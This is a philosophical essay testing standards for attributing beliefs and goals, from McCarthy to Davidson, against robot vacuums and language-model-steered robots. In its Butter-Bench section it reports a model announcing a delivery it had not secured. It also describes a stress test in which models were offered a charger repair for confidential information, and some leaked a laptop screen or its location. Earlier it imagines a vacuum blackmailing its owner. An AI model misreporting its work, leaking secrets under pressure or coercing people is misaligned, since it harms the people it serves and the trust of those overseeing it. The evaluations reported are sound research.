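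The people who disagree about whether the robot has beliefs and goals already agree about what it does and how. They disagree about the standard for attributing beliefs and goals, so further tests won't settle the question. The standards that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed range from one so generous that a thermostat has beliefs to one so demanding that a dog has none.

### Useful descriptions

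In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that a simple thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. McCarthy did not ascribe to it any opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He also saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

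McCarthy considered it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when the belief expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The attribution is also useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that engineers can understand a simple thermostat perfectly well without it. But thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the three beliefs he attributed to them, that the room is too hot, too cold or okay, describe what they have in common. When it got too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat had a false belief, and the actual fault was a valve that had stuck when another controller tried to shut off the hot water.

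By this standard, the vacuum believes that the table is by the window. Attributing this belief to it explains why it steers around an empty spot and suggests the repair, which is to erase one stored position. But an engineer could give the same explanation and suggest the same repair by saying that the record is out of date, without using the word "believes".

McCarthy set some limits on attributing beliefs. A machine's beliefs should be fairly consistent and come from observation or its other beliefs, and it should act in ways it believes will achieve its goals. He also preferred to attribute as few beliefs as would explain the behaviour. Stones therefore have none, and he found it hard to attribute any to cars, although cars are more complicated than thermostats. Many things would still count as having beliefs, including the float valve in a lavatory cistern, which would seem to have at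 least two about the water.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made successful prediction the standard. He described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its behaviour using the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one.

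As a LessWrong commenter argued about thermostats, naming a goal helps with prediction only where many actions could serve it. This is one answer to the worry that the standard makes everything a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replied that we already knew that, and had chosen the beliefs to fit. A chess player, however, usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, so knowing that the player wants to win might narrow thirty moves to six.

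But then whether something is a believer might seem to depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer doesn't need the intentional stance for a thermostat, and Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth wouldn't need it for us. Dennett imagined a prediction contest between one of these Martians and a human. They both hear Mrs Gardner learn on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and ask him to buy some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian has to calculate everything that happens on the road, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information. Dennett concluded that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective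 fact.

Dennett also thought that a simple thermostat's beliefs are minimal. If we attached the same mechanism to other equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are barely about temperature. He then imagined adding an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The improved thermostat can also buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes. If we moved it somewhere else, it would notice and respond. Eventually we can't imagine it working anywhere except in a room that needs heating, and at that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and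 about this room. Dennett saw "no magic moment" in this process at which a representation of the world first appears.

This account explains what a machine's states are about better than it explains whether they are beliefs. A vacuum with ten thousand fixed responses to household accidents would also be suited only to cleaning floors. But Dennett's additions also let the thermostat conclude that it is cold from either the shivering or the map, and use that conclusion to decide whether to buy fuel or seal a window. The tests for separate beliefs and desires check for this flexibility, which seems to matter more in the example than the tie to one environment.

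On Dennett's view, we don't need to find a model inside a robot vacuum to argue from a clean floor that it has a mind. If the intentional stance works well on the vacuum, we already know that it has beliefs, and we can then look inside for the states that deserve to be called representations.

### The unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with most of this but wanted to exclude thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes a "unity condition", which allows us to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. His example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Because one kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement, attributing a desire for food to the creature explains nothing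 more.

An animal might dig in some places, climb in others and sometimes lie in wait. These episodes have no single stimulus or movement in common, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. Bennett allowed for mistakes by including situations where food only appears to be available.

The vacuum that steers round stored positions doesn't satisfy this condition, because "it turns when it is near a stored position" covers every case. The hypothesis-testing vacuum satisfies it, because calculating what its inertial readings should be, getting rid of a paint can and blackmailing its owner have nothing in common except that each might help to get the floor clean. Dennett replied to Bennett in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), but concentrated on another of their disagreements, about the role of evolution.

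Bennett's condition seems an improvement, since it explains why most people find talk of a thermostat's beliefs silly rather than just asserting that such talk is silly. But like Dennett's standard, it depends only on behaviour. A vacuum that looked up every action in an enormous table would satisfy it as easily as one that worked out what to do.

### Putting the stance into numbers

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison between stances into a calculation. A "device" description lists how a system responds to each input. An "agent" description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. Let *M*_d be the average probability that the device descriptions gave to the actions we observed, and *M*_g the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to them. If we considered the two kinds of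 description equally likely at first, then

*P*(agent | actions) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device description specified the triangle's next move for every combination of its last move and what was in front of it. Each agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Both kinds allowed some exceptions. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities they report.

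| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to a balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route, because its balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely have led there. "Device" can be the better description without being a good one, as with the random path, which neither kind of description predicted well.

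Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall, much like the simple vacuum. Describing it as a device worked far better than saying, as people might, that it wanted to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the set value" are about equally simple.

These results depend on which descriptions the observer considers. None of the agents considered had the goal of avoiding walls or covering as much ground as possible, and a vacuum might look more like an agent if one did. The method can also favour the agent description for a system that only reacts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can choose moves without searching ahead. Fully describing its response to each position would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is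 very short. The agent description is sensible for someone playing against the program, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the program is a desire.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses a different test, which doesn't involve prediction. A system passes if its internal workings are consistent with an agent that has beliefs about what it can't observe and acts on them optimally. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, considered only outward behaviour. Their observer invents an environment and a success event, then checks whether the system's behaviour would maximise the chance of that event in that environment. If so, the observer may attribute the environment to the system as its beliefs and the event as its goal.

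McGregor and colleagues prove that we can interpret every system in this way. If a system never acts at random, there is even an interpretation that makes its behaviour the only optimal one. We can construct it by imagining an environment where any other action would make success impossible. For example, we could interpret the simple vacuum as believing that if it ever fails to turn when an obstacle presses its bumper, the floor can never be clean again. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an interpretation would ever be useful, but their framework does not yet include a way to select a better one. This is a serious gap, because Dennett's answer about the lectern was that some interpretations are useful and others are not. Virgo's theorem about good regulators has the same problem, since it implies that a doorstop has beliefs.

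Their framework also has a surprising consequence. Suppose a robot vacuum's only goal is to pick up a lost earring, and it can't detect whether it has done so. It cleans the rug first, with a 90% chance of success. If that fails, the earring must be under the sofa. The vacuum should look there next, because if it already has the earring, nothing it does now matters. We can therefore describe it as certain that the earring is under the sofa, although an onlooker with the same evidence would put the chance at 10%. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a machine behaves optimally and has unlimited memory, we can always update the beliefs we attribute to it as though it had not yet succeeded. They also show that another description, with ordinary updating, fits the same behaviour. So even optimal behaviour doesn't determine how much of it we should attribute to belief and how much to desire.

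### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle objected to McCarthy's starting point. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. He held that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this must be false. He also argued that a theory can't explain what is special about minds if it attributes beliefs to telephones and light switches too.

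McCarthy replied, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), that he had never meant to attribute beliefs to telephones and light switches. He held that attributing beliefs is useful only for describing certain systems, which sometimes include thermostats. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will understand why the furnace goes off. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in the number system even though nobody would need one just to count no objects or one object.

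This is a good reason to let a theory of belief cover simple cases, but it depends on the assumption that thermostats and people belong on the same scale. Searle assumed the opposite and openly said he was offering no argument for it. Even if he was right about thermostats, that wouldn't help us decide whether the hypothesis-testing vacuum has beliefs, because the answer in that case isn't obvious.

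Searle's own standard does cover that vacuum. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he held that only a machine with internal causal powers equivalent to a brain's could think, and that no program is enough by itself. To show that adding sensors and motors would make no difference, he imagined sitting inside a robot and following a book of rules for exchanging meaningless symbols. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out move its limbs. Searle understands none of this, and he concluded that the robot has no beliefs or desires either. He conceded that we would naturally credit a robot with a mind if it behaved enough like a person, but thought we should stop once we learned it was following a program.

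The usual reply is that any understanding would belong to the whole system and not to the person inside. Searle answered that the person could memorize all the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. McCarthy compared this to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who shared a body. The person and the process he carries out in his head can likewise differ in what they understand. McCarthy's reply seems right, at least against this argument, because we can't conclude that the process doesn't understand just because the person doesn't.

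Searle's standard is hard to apply to a vacuum because he gave no test for the causal powers he had in mind. If the hypothesis-testing vacuum runs on a program, it has beliefs by his standard only when its hardware has those powers, and nothing it does could show that it has them.

### Internal causes

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, wanted a standard that thermostats would fail for a reason an engineer could check. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he required a belief to control behaviour because of what it indicates. He distinguished the cause that triggers a process from the cause that gave the process its structure. *The Nature of Consciousness* applies this distinction to a thermostat. The furnace comes on now because the temperature has fallen, but a fall in temperature turns on the furnace because someone designed the thermostat that way. The thermostat's metal strip indicates the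 temperature by how much it bends, and its bending switches on the furnace. But what the bending indicates played a role only through the engineers, who connected the strip to the furnace because they knew what its bending indicated.

Dretske thought that learning can make this difference to the animal itself. If a bird eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick, it will avoid similar-looking butterflies. Because a state in the bird indicates such butterflies, that state has come to control what the bird does. The bird will also avoid the viceroy, a tastier butterfly with similar wings, so the state can be wrong.

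By this standard, whether the vacuum's records are beliefs depends on how it came to steer round its stored positions. They are not beliefs if engineers programmed it to do so, but they might be if it at first ignored them and then learned from its collisions that it was better to turn. The programmed vacuum and the one that learned could now behave identically. If a factory trained one vacuum and copied its memory into a thousand others, the copies would have no beliefs about tables until they learned something for themselves. Dretske accepted a similar conclusion about people, that an exact duplicate of you formed by chance would at first have no beliefs.

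That is hard to accept if we want beliefs to explain what a machine will do next, since the copies will do the same as the original. It makes more sense if we want to know who worked out the behaviour. Dretske's standard also seems too generous, because habits can meet it. The overtrained rats had learned from rewards to press their lever, but their pressing no longer depended on wanting the food.

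Jerry Fodor looked instead at what a creature can respond to. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he noted that a single-celled animal responds to properties such as the brightness of light, which the laws of nature connect directly to a simple detector. People can also respond to a shirt's being crumpled. There is no law of physics about crumpled shirts and no simple detector for them, so Fodor argued that we must infer that a shirt is crumpled from other things we detect, and that this inference requires mental representations. The vacuum's bumper responds to force and its dirt sensor to light, so neither gives it mental representations. The vacuum would need more than these sensors to pick up a crumb but leave an earring of the same size on the floor.

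However, engineers can now train a network to recognize earrings in photographs. A vacuum with such a network could respond to earrings in one fixed way, by steering away from them. It would pass Fodor's test, but it couldn't use the information for anything else. We could also trace its response to the brightness of thousands of points in a camera image, each of which a simple detector can measure. Fodor's standard shows where simple detectors are no longer enough, but a machine can meet it and still have nothing much like a belief.

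### Knowing that something has gone wrong

Donald Davidson set a far more demanding standard. He held that to have beliefs, a creature must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief. In his example, you believe there is a coin in your pocket, empty the pocket and find none. You are surprised because you notice that what you believed differs from how things are. A loud noise can startle an animal without the animal noticing any such difference. Davidson also argued that only a creature that communicates in language could have the concept of a mistake. By this standard, dogs and babies would have no beliefs, and neither would a robot vacuum that doesn't communicate in language.

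SforSingularity's idea that the hypothesis-testing vacuum has a concept of "I am failing to achieve my goals" is less demanding. But this concept and the ability to protect an outcome from disturbances can each exist without the other. Kennaway's controller protects its sensed value without representing failure, while a prisoner who wants to get out may be aware of failing but unable to do anything about it.

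A machine can also have an error signal without being aware of failure. A thermostat whose furnace is too weak to reach the set temperature keeps the furnace on, as it would if the house were almost warm enough. McCarthy imagined a better heating system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them. An engineer could build part of this with a timer that sounds an alarm if the error hasn't shrunk after an hour. The timer detects failure, but it adds only another fixed response, like the sensor that stops a vacuum's wheels when they leave the floor. It would be more reasonable to say the machine had a concept of failure if it could recognize many kinds of failure and look for the cause of each.

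Even then, the machine might not understand that it can be mistaken. You can fail without being mistaken, as when you want bread but know that the shop is shut. A mistake can also lead to success, for instance if you misread a horse's name and so bet on the winner.

We could test a vacuum for something closer to what Davidson meant. Suppose it expects a table leg and finds empty floor. The easiest response is to delete its record of the leg. But the vacuum's wheels may have slipped on a wet patch, leaving it 20 cm from its calculated position. If so, the other table legs will also be 20 cm from where it expects them. A vacuum that checked a second table before deciding what to correct would be treating its own estimate as something that could be wrong. SforSingularity's vacuum does much the same when it considers that the signals from its wheels might be misleading.

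Davidson would have required language as well, but his argument for such a high standard is not convincing. Surprise, in his sense, may require the concept of belief, but that doesn't show that only those capable of such surprise can believe there is a coin in a pocket. The rats with less training, which pressed their lever less once the food had made them ill, seem to have acted on information and a desire without thinking about their own beliefs. By Davidson's standard, we would need another name for what guides them and one-year-old children.

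SforSingularity also linked the check for failure to consciousness, but consciousness is a separate question. You still believe that Paris is in France during a dreamless sleep, and you can feel a headache without checking on any of your goals. A spreadsheet that compares sales with a target and marks the months that fall short performs such a check, but few people would think that it feels disappointed. Even if consciousness evolved in humans to help check for failure, another system might do so without it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition of an agent from "Discovering Agents" and describes that definition as functional and not phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does and leaves open what the system feels, if anything.

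### Cases in between

All these standards seem to require a yes or no, but sometimes neither answer is right, even for people. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a man called Ben who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives to the bridge, sees that it is closed and remembers what he read. The day after, he does the same. If you asked him, he would say that the bridge was closed, but he sets out for it anyway and doesn't leave extra time.

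Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. To believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in many different ways, and Ben has only some of these dispositions. Some philosophers would say instead that Ben does believe it but has a stubborn habit. Schwitzgebel compares Ben to a computer that is stable except after a print job. You could call it stable if someone wanted to play games on it, but not if a friend wanted to print a dissertation. He argues that the other main theories of belief, including Dennett's, also allow for such cases, because something can partly meet the criteria of any of them.

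A failure to act as expected doesn't always cast doubt on whether someone holds a belief. For example, a skater who believes the ice is thin might not warn the others because he would enjoy seeing them fall in.

The vacuum with stored positions is a little like Ben, though with far fewer dispositions. It steers round the place by the window even without its bumper, but it couldn't take a cup of tea to the table. If its owner asks why it keeps swerving there, "it thinks the table is still there" is a good answer. If the owner wants it to deliver tea, a better answer is that it has no idea where the table is.

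This also makes the series of ever better vacuums less puzzling. If belief requires many abilities, no single improvement has to turn a vacuum into a believer, just as no single centimetre makes a child tall. Some machines in the series may still have no beliefs at all. As Bennett points out, even when something is a matter of degree, some things can be too low on the scale to count. A thermostat probably is, because it has so few of the relevant abilities.

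In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe a small robot that moves around a table with several cylinders on it. When it finds a cylinder lying on its side, it sets the cylinder upright. They count the robot as a simple agent because it has states that represent how the cylinders are positioned, a state that motivates it to have them upright, and the ability to act on both. This is a low standard, and a robot vacuum that returns to dirty patches until they are clean might well meet it too.

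The robot varies its path more than a thermostat varies its response, since a cylinder can fall anywhere on the table. But the robot's behavior is always triggered by the same kind of sight, a fallen cylinder, so it isn't clear that it satisfies Bennett's condition. We could learn more by gluing a fallen cylinder to the table. The robot might keep tugging until its battery ran out, give up after a minute, or look for something to use as a lever. We could also give it the new goal of laying the cylinders down and see whether it already knew where they were.

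## Applying the tests to robot vacuums, from simple to adaptive

The vacuum discussed in the 2009 thread was partly imaginary. Real Roombas had more sensors than SforSingularity supposed. Later vacuums store maps, and researchers have used language models to control robots with a vacuum's body. The hypothesis-testing vacuum is still imaginary, but it is less far-fetched than it was in 2009.

### The simple vacuum

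Joe Jones and a colleague proposed the Roomba to iRobot in 1999, and the company launched it in 2002. Jones (2020), in *Don't Fear the Robot*, explains that its program needs at least two behaviours. "Cruise" drives the motors forward regardless of the sensors. "Escape" responds to two switches behind the front bumper, spinning the robot right if the left switch closes and left if the right switch closes. When both behaviours send commands, Escape takes priority. Given enough time, the robot's random path covers the whole floor. Driving in neat rows would have required position sensing, which would have added over $1,000 to the cost at the time, so the first Roomba kept no record of where it was.

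*Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent by Jones and Mass (2007), adds modes for following an obstacle's edge and spiralling over one spot. This sort of cleaning works well. In IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CTO Paolo Pirjanian Talks Present and Future of Robotics*, Pirjanian cited a Consumer Reports test in which the Roomba cleaned better than all its rivals, including, he implied, those that drove in straight lines. We therefore can't conclude from good cleaning that a robot has a map.

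Powers's test identifies the state of the robot's bumper, not dirt, as the controlled variable. If we push a chair against the bumper, Escape turns the robot until the switch opens again. If we disconnect the switches, the robot keeps pushing against the chair.

An episode from the Roomba's development shows how little the program depends on the dirt. About two weeks before iRobot had to freeze the design, the engineers ran the latest prototype over some test dirt and found the dirt still there. Jones spread crushed Cheerios on a glass table, watched the brush from below and saw it flinging particles in all directions. Extending the cover behind the brush solved the problem. This was a real version of the trick with the paint can, and the program had no input that could have registered the failure.

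While an obstacle presses the bumper, the switches carry a little information about where it is, which satisfies the correlation definition of a model. Once the robot has turned away, neither behaviour keeps a record of the collision. The robot then has no internal structure to compare with the room's, nothing it can run to make a prediction, and nothing it could use for a new goal.

By McCarthy's standard, we could still say that the vacuum believes something is on its left. But Bennett's unity condition rules this out because the same kind of stimulus always produces the same kind of movement, and Dretske's standard rules it out because engineers connected the switches to the motors. The sensible verdict is that the vacuum has no beliefs or desires. Jones reports that when people tell him what a Roomba is thinking, they always imagine intentions and intricate plans that aren't there. He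 would have to reconsider if a Roomba hit the same table a few times and then began to turn before reaching it, even with its bumper disconnected.

### The sensor-added vacuum

SforSingularity expected a Roomba held in the air to carry on as if it were cleaning, but at least some Roombas had a sensor that could detect this. iRobot's *Roomba Open Interface (OI) Specification*, a manual for controlling a Roomba from a computer, lists safety features for stairs and dropped wheels. In "safe" mode, the motors stop when a wheel drops. "Full" mode turns these features off, so a computer could keep the wheels spinning in mid-air. In this respect, the improved vacuum DanArmak imagined was an ordinary Roomba. A single command could turn it back into the simple vacuum, and it seems implausible that this would remove a belief.

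iRobot's engineers found other uses for the signal. One patent with the same title as Jones and Mass's covers a robot that uses the rate of wheel drops as an input to its control system, and another with that title covers a robot that slows down when a wheel drops. These are sensible additions, but they don't make contact with the floor a controlled variable. If you lift the robot, its wheels lose contact exactly as they would if it were switched off, and stopping the motors does nothing to restore it.

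Some Roombas store an estimate of the room's size, based on the longest distance they have travelled without hitting anything, and so finish sooner in a small room. The estimate stands for something the robot isn't currently sensing, so it is closer to a model than a bumper switch is. However, it is only one number, and the robot uses it only to decide how long to clean. An engineer would have to write a new program for the robot to use it for anything else, such as estimating how many chairs would fit in the room.

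The standards therefore give much the same results as for the simple vacuum. McCarthy could also attribute to the robot a belief that it is off the floor, and Bennett and Dretske would still say no. To test for more than this, we could tie the wheels up so that the drop sensors don't trigger, then hold the robot in the air. If it detected that it hadn't bumped into anything for ten minutes, tried a turn and checked whether its other sensors registered movement, it would be treating the wheel signal as evidence that might be wrong. The verdict should then change, unless its engineers had simply added a rule for this case too.

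### The mapping vacuum

A vacuum that builds a map needs to know where it is to add a wall in the right place, but it needs the map to work out where it is. Engineers call the solution simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. iRobot's Roomba 980 used a map of the home. Colin Angle, who ran iRobot, said in Popular Science's *How iRobot Could Control Your Smart Home And Become Your Butler* that a vacuum's mission is "to get everywhere it can get to". Dyson's Spot+Scrub Ai, a 2026 model, has a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. It also detects stains and makes repeated passes over them, according to the *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* (2026).

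A list of sensors doesn't tell us what a vacuum will do when the home changes, and a software update may alter its behaviour. An owner can find out with three experiments:

- Move an armchair. Avoiding it in its new position proves little, because the lidar detects it there. The useful observation is whether the vacuum now cleans the patch where the chair used to stand.
- Lift the vacuum during a run and put it down in another room. If it only counts the turns of its wheels, it will carry on as though it had never moved. If it compares its readings with the map, it can work out which room it is in.
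- Close a door. A vacuum without a map can only treat the door as a wall. One with a map might try another entrance, come back later or report that it missed a room.

These experiments also help identify the controlled variable. Angle's description suggests that a mapping vacuum controls coverage, how much of the reachable floor it has recorded as visited. We can test this by putting a box on the floor and removing it before the vacuum finishes. If the vacuum returns to the patch where the box was, it protects coverage from that disturbance. If we then sprinkle flour on a patch it has already visited and it doesn't go back, it isn't controlling cleanliness.

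The stain detector might add a second controlled variable. "Repeated passes" could mean three passes over every stain, which would be a fixed response, or cleaning until the camera no longer detects the stain. Sticking a photograph of a coffee stain to the floor could show which it is. A fixed routine would make three passes over the photograph, while a feedback loop would keep cleaning until some other rule stopped it.

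The map satisfies the correlation and structural definitions of a model, since its distances correspond to distances in the home and it changes when the walls do. It also satisfies the use definition if the vacuum plans routes with it, because a route to the kitchen depends on doorways that the vacuum can't yet sense. But the map covers only places, not how suction affects dirt, so the vacuum can have a good model of the home and still lack information about whether it is cleaning.

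Suppose the map shows a hall leading to both the kitchen and the bathroom, and a second way into the kitchen through the dining room. If the map records that the door to the hall is closed, a vacuum heading for the kitchen should go through the dining room, while one heading for the bathroom should give up or wait. The vacuum's action depends on both its destination and what the map shows. Changing a thermostat's setting can have the same effect as changing its reading, but no change of destination would have the same effect on every journey as marking the hall door closed on the map.

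The map can also serve goals other than cleaning. iRobot hoped that a future robot butler would navigate by such a map. A hedge-fund manager told Fortune (2017) that the company's rivals were making cleaning products, "not a mapping robot". Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues have since used a map of this kind for deliveries in *Butter-Bench* (2025), on a robot with an iRobot base. The map therefore passes the test that the vacuum with stored table positions failed, but someone still has to write a program that accepts each new errand.

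The destination can be the vacuum's goal as well as the owner's, even though the owner chose it. A goal is defined here as a state that the world is to be made to fit, and that definition doesn't depend on who set the goal. A taxi driver likewise wants to reach the place a passenger chose. The destination in the vacuum's memory keeps guiding it after the owner has left the house, and it combines with the map to produce the route.

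Unlike the vacuum, the driver has a reason for accepting the errand. The driver wants the fare and may stop if the passenger can't pay. We could clean the kitchen by hand, show the vacuum's camera the spotless floor, and check whether the vacuum still cleans there. If it does, nothing it has learned about the floor affects the value of its destination, so it fails the test for desire that Heyes and Dickinson used on rats.

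Charging is a better candidate for a goal of the vacuum's own. VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* reports that Roombas from the second generation onwards look for their charging base at the end of each session by following infrared beacons. A mapping vacuum could plan a route there instead. Suppose someone fitted a fresh battery on the way. If the vacuum then turned round to resume cleaning, its route would depend on its current need for charge. A rule comparing the voltage with a threshold could produce the same behaviour, so turning round would be only slight evidence that the vacuum has a goal of its own.

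This vacuum easily meets McCarthy's standard for having beliefs about the layout. It also meets Dennett's, because someone who knows its map and destination can predict its route through many different homes without knowing its program. Whether it meets Bennett's condition is less clear. Its detours share no single movement, but one description, "it follows the shortest open path on its map", might cover them all. Dretske would deny that the vacuum has beliefs if engineers programmed it to steer by the map, even though it gathered the map's contents itself. Davidson would also deny it, although a vacuum that corrects its estimated position after someone has moved it does a little of what he thought belief required.

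The most reasonable verdict is that a mapping vacuum of this kind has simple beliefs about where things are and goals about where to go, but no beliefs about cleaning and no desire for a clean floor. This depends on the vacuum using its map to choose routes. Some vacuums might draw a map only for the owner's phone, which would give them no more beliefs than a floor plan glued inside the casing would. The owner could check by adding a false wall to the stored map. If the vacuum's routes stayed the same, the verdict would be the same as for the simple vacuum.

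### A vacuum steered by a language model

Butter-Bench is a test by Andon Labs. Its robot, a TurtleBot 4, has an iRobot base, a camera, a lidar and a tray, but it can't clean. A language model chooses one action at a time, such as driving forward, taking a photograph, looking at the map, going to coordinates on it or sending someone a message. Separate software maintains the map and carries out the movements.

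Sharrock and colleagues gave six models five attempts at each of six tasks. According to Andon Labs' post *LLM robots can't pass butter*, three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout also steered the robot from a computer for comparison, the same way the models did.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
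| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in steps of up to 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, averaged 40%, and the people averaged 95%. The test had only five attempts per task, all in one building, and gave no credit for partial success. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified a paper bag as likely to hold the butter, turned to get a better look and lost track of its position. This counted as a failure, although checking was sensible.

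The recipient who has left the desk is much like the table moved from the window. The map gave the person's usual place and the camera showed that nobody was there, but no model requested the person's location or looked elsewhere. The waiting task helps identify the controlled variable. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then set off for its dock six seconds later. On that run, it brought about its own arrival and a message, but did nothing to make sure the person had the butter.

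In the route task, the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when a wall was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus's 60% result to luck, because failed attempts made the robot drift round the corner until it was close enough. The system had a good map, but the part that chose the actions could hardly use it.

However, these robots could change their route in response to what they were told, which no Roomba in the 2009 thread could do. SforSingularity had pointed out that telling a Roomba it was in mid-air would change nothing. The models at first tried to drive down stairs, but they began to avoid stairs once someone told them that the robot had wheels. Poor control still sent the robot over the edge when it went closer to photograph some stairs.

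During development, the charging dock failed while the battery was at 19%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 correctly reported that docking had timed out and the battery wasn't charging, suggested that the sensors might be unable to detect the dock, and asked for someone to check the dock's power supply. After about twenty more attempts, it wrote that the system had achieved consciousness, and it composed a musical about docking. Newer models did not respond this way. The early messages are better evidence of a concept of failure than the later ones, because they identified the fault, listed possible causes and proposed a remedy.

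Andon Labs then made it appear to other models that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, perhaps without recognizing that the screen's contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the screen's contents but revealed where the laptop was. Someone would have to make the same requests of a robot with a full battery to show that a desire for charge influenced these responses.

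These scores are for models from October 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. According to Import AI (2026), Opus 4.1 could not complete any of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot by itself in August 2025, but in May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on eleven navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot that had a separate controller for walking. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 54 points out of 100. One task put invisible walls between the robot and a visible goal, rather like the card between James's filings and the magnet. Opus 4.6 scored 15% on it, and the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 3%. In a real office, no model completed even one loop of the corridors.

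By November 2026, navigation results were much better. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine models steered a simulated humanoid through unfamiliar scenes, and all of them got full marks for getting around a warehouse without moving the packages. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks, but no model got any laundry into a washing machine. The robots and tasks differ from those in Butter-Bench, so we can't use these results to predict a current model's score there, but they make it unsafe to assume that the model would still fail to notice an empty desk.

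Speed remains a problem. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, pauses for seconds at a time before moving and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Like Kennaway's controller, it therefore copes much less well with fast disturbances, such as a dog running across the room, than with slow ones, such as a moved sofa.

The test closest to actual vacuuming is by Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*. They put an older model, GPT-4o, in charge of a TurtleBot 4 that simulated cleaning, and prompted it to keep the home clean while respecting the owner's values. GPT-4o put off cleaning when someone was watching a film, started when the person was only looking at a phone, and held back when a dog was moving about nearby. During simulated cleaning, the robot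 drove straight until it hit something and then turned in a random direction, like an early Roomba. The system could decide when cleaning was appropriate, but it didn't measure dirt, so it had no feedback loop for getting the floor clean.

Abbo and colleagues observed only a few situations and gave no scores. But in the film and phone cases, different information led to different actions under the same goal, and in Butter-Bench one map served several errands. So both halves of the separation between belief and desire are present, at least in outline. Bennett's condition is also met, because looking for a package, sending a message and waiting have little in common except their purpose. The results for the 2025 models are more mixed by Dennett's standard. We would predict that a rational agent who found an empty desk would look for the person, and that prediction failed every time.

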